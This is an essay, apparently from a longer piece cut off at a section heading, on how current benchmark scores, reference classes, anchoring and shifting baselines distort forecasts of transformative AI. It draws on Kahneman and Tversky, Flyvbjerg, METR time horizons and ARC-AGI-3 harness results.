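# How present performance shapes forecasts of transformative technology

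## What it means to judge a future capability against the present

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do in the future and what will follow from it. A forecaster has to start from something known, and the easiest thing to use is current performance, such as the range of this year's electric cars, the price of this year's solar panels, or the test score of this year's best computer program. Estimates tend to stay close to that starting point. This usually does little harm, because most things change slowly, but it can do a lot of harm when a technology's performance might multiply within a few years. Most examples now come from artificial intelligence (AI), because people have made so many forecasts about it recently and some have already turned out right or wrong.

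A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a December 2025 estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR put the 50 per cent time horizon of one frontier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

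Transformative AI is AI that changes society or economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and add that forecasters often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. A company could have such a system in its laboratory long before anyone's job changed. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

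### Three meanings of "baseline"

People who argue about such forecasts like to appeal to "the baseline", and they can mean quite different things by it. Take an office worker who types 30 words a minute and has just started a six-month typing course. How fast will she type at the end? (The numbers are invented.)

Her present speed, measured on a known date, is the reference level from which everyone will count her improvement. A friend who knows only that figure expects her to be "somewhat better than now" and guesses 35.

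According to the school's records, earlier students who arrived at about 30 words a minute left at 55 on average. These students form a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Someone who knows only that a new student belongs to this class should guess that she will reach 55. If the question were whether she will finish the course, the base rate would be the share of earlier students who finished.

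Suppose an employer has a secretary who types 80 words a minute and wants to know whether a newcomer will match him. Using his speed as a yardstick, the employer guesses that she will reach 70, "nearly as good", although his speed is no evidence of how quickly anyone learns. In AI the usual yardstick is human performance. A system can improve enormously and still fall short of it, or pass it with a small improvement, so the gap between a system and human performance is a poor guide to how fast the system is improving.

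Nobody in the story has a fact wrong, yet the guesses range from 35 to 70. Such confusion is easy because "baseline" has more than one meaning. In AI papers it is often a score, either a person's or an earlier system's. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses "baseline prediction" for what you would predict about a case if you knew only its category. If you had to guess the height of a woman in New York City, the baseline prediction would be the average for women there, and you should raise your guess if you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team.

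### The inside view and the outside view

Reference classes are respected in forecasting because of research on planning. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster has. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels generally sell. They argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scant and unreliable.

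One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even after plenty of experience with projects that ran late. This happens partly because planners who think through a job stage by stage seldom calculate the combined chance of a mishap. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no workers strike and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Adding a margin for overruns rarely fixes the estimate, because the padded figure stays too close to the original, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", which means asking how long such projects usually take. Forecasting from the record of similar cases later became known as the outside view, and forecasting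 from the details of the case as the inside view.

Kahneman learned the difference from his own experience. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, with a couple of chapters done, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others, how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had all needed at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. He calls the close match a fluke and warns against counting it as evidence for the method. The record of comparable teams did give the right order of magnitude, which the team's own estimates had missed.

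The team went wrong by projecting from present performance. They knew how long the finished chapters had taken and assumed they would keep up that pace, but those chapters were easier than the later ones, and everyone was most committed while writing them. Forecasters who rely on the present can therefore be too cautious if they assume today's level of performance will last, or too hopeful if they assume today's pace will.

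Knowing about the fallacy offers little protection against it. Buehler et al. (1994) describe people who believe their own predictions are usually unrealistic and still make optimistic predictions about the next task. In their best-known study, 37 psychology students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average, or in 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took an average of 55.5 days.

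### Three steps from past cases to a forecast

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, shows how planners can apply the outside view to roads, railways and bridges. He had reason to want a new method. Rail projects had overrun their cost forecasts by 44.7 per cent on average and roads by 20.4 per cent, and in seventy years of records the forecasts had not become more accurate. His procedure, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

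1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. Forty per cent of them had overrun by at most 10 per cent, and 80 per cent by at most 32 per cent.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution. A planner who accepts a 20 per cent risk of going over budget adds 32 per cent, so a £100 million motorway becomes a £132 million one. A planner who accepts an even chance adds 15 per cent.

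The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Even with that allowance, their estimate was below the £357 million that the record of rail projects implied for an even chance of staying within budget, and further below the £400 million implied for an 80 per cent chance.

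A planner may depart from the class, but needs grounds for doing so. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller addition only to managers who can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) states the rule more generally, saying that an unbiased inside view should either agree with the outside view or come with clear and reliable evidence of why this project differs. That puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to be an exception, which seems fair when the class contains 172 finished roads.

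### Turning the outside view on other people's claims

In all these cases, the outside view tempers people's excessive optimism about their own plans. In debates about transformative technology, people mostly use it to dispute someone else's prediction of enormous change, on the grounds that such changes hardly ever happen.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky looks for ways to formalise this reply, the reaction "That's too wild". One version holds that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one in history. He answers that this century looks unusual for many reasons, even before considering the details of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress himself, is blunter in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Someone had told him that since nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb in capability once general AI exists),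 any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study. He had heard people use the term for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut-feeling corrections for bias and discomfort with claims that resemble science fiction, and he guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class at all. That figure is his impression from remembered conversations, and he has a stake in the argument, but his complaint does not depend on it. Flyvbjerg's method is credible because it draws on data from completed projects, whereas a feeling that something sounds strange has no such data behind it, even when people call it the outside view.

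The method can fairly be used on other people's claims. The British government used it this way when it required local authorities to add Flyvbjerg's percentages to their bids for transport money. Flyvbjerg believes that many promoters deliberately understate costs to win funding, and companies that sell AI or raise money on its promise have similar motives to overstate. But doubters aren't neutral either, since people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how long other people's will.

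The more important difference is the shortage of cases. Kahneman and Tversky set aside problems that are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record, because the expert then has only singular information to go on. Their example was predicting when medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg concedes that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), he and his co-authors expect such failures in "very few instances". That is reassuring for someone planning motorways, but forecasters of transformative AI are concerned with those few instances. Sarma and colleagues conclude that because AGI is unprecedented, historical analogies are of limited value in predicting it.

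Still, the textbook team would also have said that its case was unique. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a strong tendency among decision makers to regard their problems as unique. According to Kahneman and Tversky, detailed knowledge and close involvement strengthen this impression. Few people have more of either than those who build frontier models. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested comparing cases by a different quantity. Two novel products may have unrelated development costs, but a forecaster can still compare the percentages by which they overran their budgets. Similarly, a forecaster with no past arrivals of transformative AI to study can measure how fast scores rose on past benchmarks.

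Without a reference class, even the neutral starting point depends on framing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which puts the chance at 0.4 per cent, gives the example of a twenty-sided die weighted in some unknown way. The chance of rolling a 20 could be put at 50 per cent, because it will either happen or not, or at 5 per cent, because the die has twenty faces. The paper favours 5 per cent for the die and argues that AGI resembles it, because there are many separate ways for AGI not to arrive in time, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cripples chip production. But the future, unlike a die, has no fixed number of outcomes, and an optimist could just as well split "it arrives" into twenty different routes.

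### When the pull of the present is justified

Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for how far a forecaster should let a default hold back a bold estimate:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such predictions and the outcomes, from 0 for worthless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. For example, an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. His corrected forecast is the average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy gap between his estimate and the average, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve forecasting practice and acknowledged that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

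They also anticipated the objection that matters most for transformative technology, which is that the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly declaring many ordinary ones exceptional, and that in most situations this does more harm than good. That is surely true of book sales, but where one missed case could be on the scale of the industrial revolution, a planner might accept many false alarms. This is a reason to prepare for the outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

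The forecaster must also choose the formula's default, and it is easy to mistake today's value for it. Suppose the typing teacher thinks the new student is gifted and expects 75 words a minute, and that ρ for such hunches is 0.4. Correcting towards the class average of 55 gives 63. Correcting towards the student's present speed of 30 gives 48, which is less than the average student achieves. The second forecast underestimates how much typing courses improve students' speed, although it looks more cautious.

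A prior is the estimate a forecaster holds before considering the details of a case. Today's value is a good prior only if similar quantities have usually changed little over periods of the same length. When a forecast stays close to the present, readers can therefore ask what historical record supports it, and whether the forecaster consulted that record or just started from the current value.

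## Deciding what counts as present performance

Forecasters have to establish what present performance is before asking how much it should restrain a forecast. A typist's speed can be measured with a stopwatch and a page of text, but measuring an AI system's performance requires several choices, each of which can change the result substantially.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both from the day of the launch. A forecaster who starts from the lower score has more than a third of the test left to forecast, but almost nothing if they start from the higher one.

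### One model, two set-ups

A language model can't play a game on its own. It needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between them. Under the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra under both, at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

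| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard column, changing only the reasoning setting moves the score by 45 points, and more reasoning doesn't always raise it, since "low" did worse than "none". In the other column, the setting hardly affects the score. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000.

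OpenAI had noticed the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A forecaster who had started from 13.3 would have counted the 25-point increase as progress in AI, although the model was the same. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

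A forecaster can take a reference level from either harness, but can't switch harnesses when measuring a change. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and admits that the news site had printed the comparison itself. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, or 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large jump between two models from one company.

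A score of 99.9 per cent is also a poor starting point because it can hardly go up. A better model would get almost the same score, and a forecaster who kept using the test would conclude that progress had stopped.

### Which system, and how reliable

The choice of system matters as much as the choice of harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier model than Sol, scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and could barely play the games. Someone whose idea of AI comes from GPT-5.5 and someone who has just used Astra will disagree about what AI can do now, before either makes a forecast. The best system is the right starting point for forecasting what AI will be able to do, but the system most offices use, which may be a generation or two behind, is a better one for forecasting what will happen in offices.

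The best system that exists can also differ from the best one the public can use. Developers train and test a model before releasing it, so their staff see how well it performs first. The release may also come in stages. For example, OpenAI gave Astra to a number of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Outsiders usually can't measure an unreleased model, but they can write "best public system" instead of "best system".

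Measured performance also depends on the success rate chosen. To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses a chosen rate. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, nearly eleven times its horizon of 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve commonly used for such data) passes through both points, the horizon at 90 per cent would be only about seven minutes. That figure is a rough extrapolation, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks when the user needs reliability.

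How reliable a system must be depends on how it is used, so neither of METR's figures is the true one. A programmer who can check the result and try again may get a lot out of a system that fails half the time, while a hospital that wants to act on the output unchecked would find 80 per cent far too low. The choice of success rate also affects forecast dates. The 50 per cent horizon is eleven times as long as the 80 per cent one, a gap of about three and a half doublings, so if both double at the same pace, the 80 per cent horizon will reach any given length about three and a half doubling times later.

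### Levels that have gone stale

A measurement that was correct when taken becomes wrong as a reference level if enough time passes. When a quantity doubles at a steady pace, an old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(age ÷ doubling time). If a capability doubles every six months, for example, a thirteen-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(13/6), or about 4.5.

A poll can realistically be published thirteen months after its respondents answered. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a poll of 1,527 American adults by the authors' research firm, XandY. The report is from December 2024, but the respondents answered in November 2023. The delay is not a problem as long as readers treat the poll as evidence about 2023. The same applies to surveys of forecasters, whose answers reflect the systems that existed when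 they responded.

People may also judge present performance by an outdated impression. Someone who tried a chatbot once, caught it inventing a reference and never went back could well be picturing that version when asked about the next ten years. This is plausible, and most people who discuss AI can name an example, but we can't tell from examples how common it is among forecasters or how much it changes their forecasts. Survey designers could easily find out by asking respondents which system they have in mind and when they last used it.

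### When each new level becomes normal

A forecaster with an up-to-date figure can still misjudge how much has changed if the old level has been forgotten. In the standard account, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that number as normal. If stocks fall by 30 per cent during each of four successive careers, 76 per cent of the fish are gone (1 − 0.7⁴), but no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30 per cent.

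If each yearly release of a technology is 50 per cent better than the last, performance improves about 58-fold over ten releases. A user who compares each release only with the one before sees just a 50 per cent improvement each time.

The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome is fairly good for the natural environment. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages saw the past state of things such as fish stocks, climate and wildlife. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 fitted the theory, with older people holding the higher baseline. But every study compared old and young people at a single moment rather than following the same population over time, so the differences might not mean that norms had moved. Some older people may also overestimate how many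 fish there used to be. The evidence is thinner in other fields. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* found some sign of the syndrome in 54 per cent of 84 articles about people's knowledge of plants, usually anecdotal remarks.

Almost all of this research concerns decline. Soga and Gaston say that baselines could in theory shift upwards too, but they can't tell whether such shifts are rare or researchers just haven't looked for them. The idea that people get used to better technology and forget how bad it used to be is a plausible analogy with fisheries, but these studies don't test it. Whether or not it's true, a forecaster can guard against the effect by putting the scores from three or four years ago beside the current one, which takes a few minutes.

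### The AI effect

People may also change their minds about how significant an AI achievement was. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it doesn't. Alan Turing anticipated something similar when he observed that we are little tempted to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. The paper gives this as a reason he wanted ordinary people, not experts, to judge the Turing test.

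The habit would distort a reference level. Someone who stops counting each task once AI masters it will find the list of AI's real achievements as short this year as last year. AI performance then seems never to improve, and a no-change forecast, which predicts that the future value will equal today's, seems to have been very accurate.

Anecdotes about the AI effect are plentiful, but people who tell them pick the ones that support it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that people stopped seeing chess as a sign of thought after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that hardly anyone paid attention when a model passed the Turing test in 2025.

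In a poll by Gustafson and colleagues, only 31 per cent of respondents counted navigation apps as AI and 38 per cent counted translation tools, against 61 per cent for chatbots. That pattern fits the theory that technologies lose the AI label as they become commonplace, but a single poll can't show that anyone changed their mind, since the same people might never have thought of navigation as AI. Only 58 per cent called humanoid robots that hold conversations AI, which fits the theory rather badly, because such robots are hardly commonplace and should have kept the label.

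Experiments come closer to testing the effect itself. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin describe four, with nearly 5,000 participants, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some people read about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. When rating what is essential to being human, those who had read about AI gave more weight to traits that machines seemed to lack, such as having beliefs or a personality. They did not give less weight to traits that machines shared, such as logic and language, so the experiments support half of the popular story. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint on art, reports a similar shift. After judging an AI-made sculpture, people put more weight on criteria that apply less to AI when they judged a human-made one. Both studies are about the value people place on human traits and human work,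 which isn't quite the same as their estimate of what machines can do.

Some researchers deny that the critics are cheating. François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that talk of an AI effect confuses the process of intelligence with what that process produces. A person who plays excellent chess must have been able to learn difficult things, so in people the skill is evidence of intelligence. But a chess machine's skill comes from its programmers' intelligence, and the machine may be unable to learn anything else. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds that new tests may simply reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

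Chollet has a point about chess, but a forecaster only needs to check whether people stated their standard before or after the result, not settle the philosophy. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that full marks would not prove AGI had arrived, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this after Astra's success. It had also guessed that people would continue to need fewer moves than AI, but it reported that Astra, under the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

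### Human performance as a yardstick

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of moves among the players who completed it. Players who failed a level therefore had no influence on its baseline. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent, although ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, which makes 100 per cent sound like the human level. A journalist could therefore describe a model that scored 60 per cent as well below human performance or comfortably above it, depending on which figure they used.

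People also tend to overestimate the gap in intelligence between a weak human and a strong one. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and extends far to the right. We deal socially only with other humans, so the differences between them look large to us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, an AI system could look hopeless for a long time and then go from dim to brilliant before anyone had adjusted their expectations.

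The research group AI Impacts examined how long AI has taken to cross the range of human performance in particular tasks. Its pages include *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and similar ones on Go and the image-labelling test ImageNet.

| Task | Years to reach the lower human level | Years from lower to upper human level | Years from there to the best of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
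| Chess (beginner to superhuman) | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go (beginner to superhuman) | 0 to 19 | more than 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet (untrained to trained person) | more than 14 | 3 | 5 |

AI Impacts estimates that programs playing the video game StarCraft took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. Chess programs spent about five-sixths of their history between the level of a human beginner and that of the world champion. Neither history looks like a sudden leap past humans. Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet much faster, but that range was narrower, from a person with no training to a person with some.

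Go can support either side, depending on the starting point chosen. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children, even with a large handicap in the programs' favour, to beating the champion Lee Sedol, but only six months to get from never having won a professional game to beating him. Those six months were the part that most people watched.

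The times in the table don't refute Yudkowsky's drawing, because it shows distance, and even a short distance can take decades to cross if progress is slow. His scale also measures general intelligence, whereas the table covers two board games and a picture test. Data on other tasks are hard to get, partly because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found, researchers test some programs only against experts, which leaves the lower end of the human range unmeasured. But the table is evidence against using the drawing to conclude that a system at the level of a poor player must be about to beat everyone.

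### Thresholds that refer to a past rate

Sometimes the reference level is a rate of progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts) about a threefold acceleration.

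Their question used a measure called effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation that goes into a model (its compute) with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters had to give the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

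Compressing six years of exponential growth into two means cubing the yearly growth factor, which is easy to mistake for tripling it. Suppose effective compute grew fourfold a year in the earlier period (an invented figure). Over six years, it would grow by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold (4³) each year, rather than 12-fold.

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When the organisers told them to assume that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. For events such as a COVID-sized disaster or a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent and the superforecasters'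 all below 0.5 per cent, and assuming the threefold acceleration did not remove the difference. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided. METR rightly calls the results only suggestive, since there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

The reference period matters as much as the answers. METR's introduction describes the same threefold acceleration as fitting the progress of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into every year. The formal question uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was faster in the later period, the introduction describes a faster pace than the question does. A fixed period at least keeps the threshold constant. If forecasters always compared the pace with that of the previous year or two, progress could speed up tenfold in small steps without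 ever counting as an acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold has a further difficulty in the words "attributable to AI". The formal question in METR's exercise counts growth in effective compute whatever its cause, so a huge increase in spending on chips could meet it. To attribute an acceleration to AI, one has to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and nobody can observe that. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old rate:

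- If the old rate would have continued without AI, then AI has doubled the pace.
- If larger budgets alone would have raised the pace to 1.5 times the old rate, AI's contribution is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.
- If progress would have slowed to 0.7 of the old rate because the easy discoveries were gone, AI's contribution is 2 ÷ 0.7, or nearly 2.9.

The observed speed is the same in all three cases, but it just meets a twofold threshold in the first, misses it in the second and easily passes it in the third.

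A laboratory could try to estimate the missing rate by having some researchers work without AI for a while, but this would measure AI's effect on particular tasks, which can be much larger than its effect on a whole project. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times. The comparison also gets harder over time, because researchers who have used AI for years no longer work the way they did before. Any estimate of how much AI speeds up research therefore depends on an assumption about what would happen without AI, and publishers of the estimate should state that assumption next to it.

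### A record to make before forecasting

All of these choices fit on half a page. Here is how a forecaster might fill it in for a question about ARC-AGI-3:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, best public model tested |
| Test | ARC-AGI-3, the Semi-Private set of games |
| Set-up | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |
| What the score measures | Moves needed, relative to a human baseline |
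| Success rate, for a time horizon | Not applicable |
| Level and who measured it | 62.7%, ARC Prize |
| Date of measurement | September 2026 |
| Earlier level under the same harness | 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Human yardstick | Median moves among players who completed the level |
| Past period and causes counted, for a question about speed | Not applicable |
| Result that would change the forecaster's mind | Written down now, before the next model arrives |

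## Wording the question so that the baseline does not set the answer

Most forecasting questions introduce numbers besides the measured present level. For example, "Will the best score pass 80 per cent by 2028?" contains a score and a year. Either can act as an anchor and pull the answer towards it, even if the number is unreasonable.

### How a number pulls an estimate

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates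 by 20, so about 36 per cent of the difference carried over. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to technology forecasting. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. With so little time, people multiply the first few numbers and guess upwards from there, but not nearly far enough.

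Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for anchoring. The first is insufficient adjustment. People may start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which leaves them too close to the anchor. The second is selective recall, in which the anchor may influence which evidence comes to mind. Someone who considers whether the UN figure could be 65 per cent thinks of reasons why it might be high, and still has those reasons in mind when making an estimate. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed this account in the 1990s. It fits a later experiment in which a suggested price for a used car swayed German car experts less if they first had to give arguments against it.

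Both accounts may be right, for different anchors. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2001) asked American students when George Washington became president. Most didn't know the year (1789), but they knew it came after the country declared independence in 1776. They could estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water, 32 °F, and adjusting down. When students thought aloud, they described adjusting from an anchor far more often if they had come up with it themselves than if the experimenters had supplied it. Other participants answered while nodding or shaking their heads. Nodding, a gesture of acceptance, kept people's answers closer to their own anchors but had no such effect with supplied anchors. In a 2006 follow-up, Epley and Gilovich also asked for the range of answers that seemed plausible. The estimates lay towards the end of the range nearest the anchor, as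 expected if people stop adjusting at the first value they can accept.

More effort should help forecasters who start from this year's score, because they resemble the students who started from 1776. It may help survey respondents less when they read a threshold someone else chose, because they are more like the people who were shown a number on the wheel.

Anchoring has replicated unusually well for a finding in psychology. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions, such as one about the height of Mount Everest, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four effects replicated and were larger than in the original study. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people just happen to see, such as a figure in a product's name. Shanks and colleagues (2020) looked for that effect and found no good evidence of it. Anchoring seems to require that people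 pay some attention to the number, which they do when it is part of a survey question.

A forecast close to today's level is not necessarily anchored, because today's score is real evidence about next year's, unlike a wheel of fortune number in a question about the UN. To separate anchoring from the use of evidence, a researcher has to vary the number or the wording and see whether the answers change with it.

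### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey about human extinction. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), adds a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

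| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, beside examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test. His team cut the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Perhaps they had no figure in mind and only meant "very unlikely". A percentage can evidently express a mood as well as a probability. Karger also recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing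 extinction at about 15 per cent.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. The same people had also answered before, so some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high. The format alone could explain part of the drop. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5 per cent", so someone who wants to convey a slight risk would have to choose longer odds than the equivalent percentage. This effect seems unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000, and the test with the shortened list suggests that the examples caused much of the drop.

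Neither 5 per cent nor 1 in 15 million should therefore count as the public's real estimate. The list of rare events shown with the odds gave people an anchor, but percentages have anchors too, because people who think in whole numbers seldom write anything below 1. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee, speaking personally, guessed that their answers would change less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 6 per cent into less than 0.01 per cent if it worked in the same direction. The problem is probably much milder for forecasts in the middle of the scale, where people have more practice and a change of format leaves less room for error.

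### Years, probabilities, tasks and jobs

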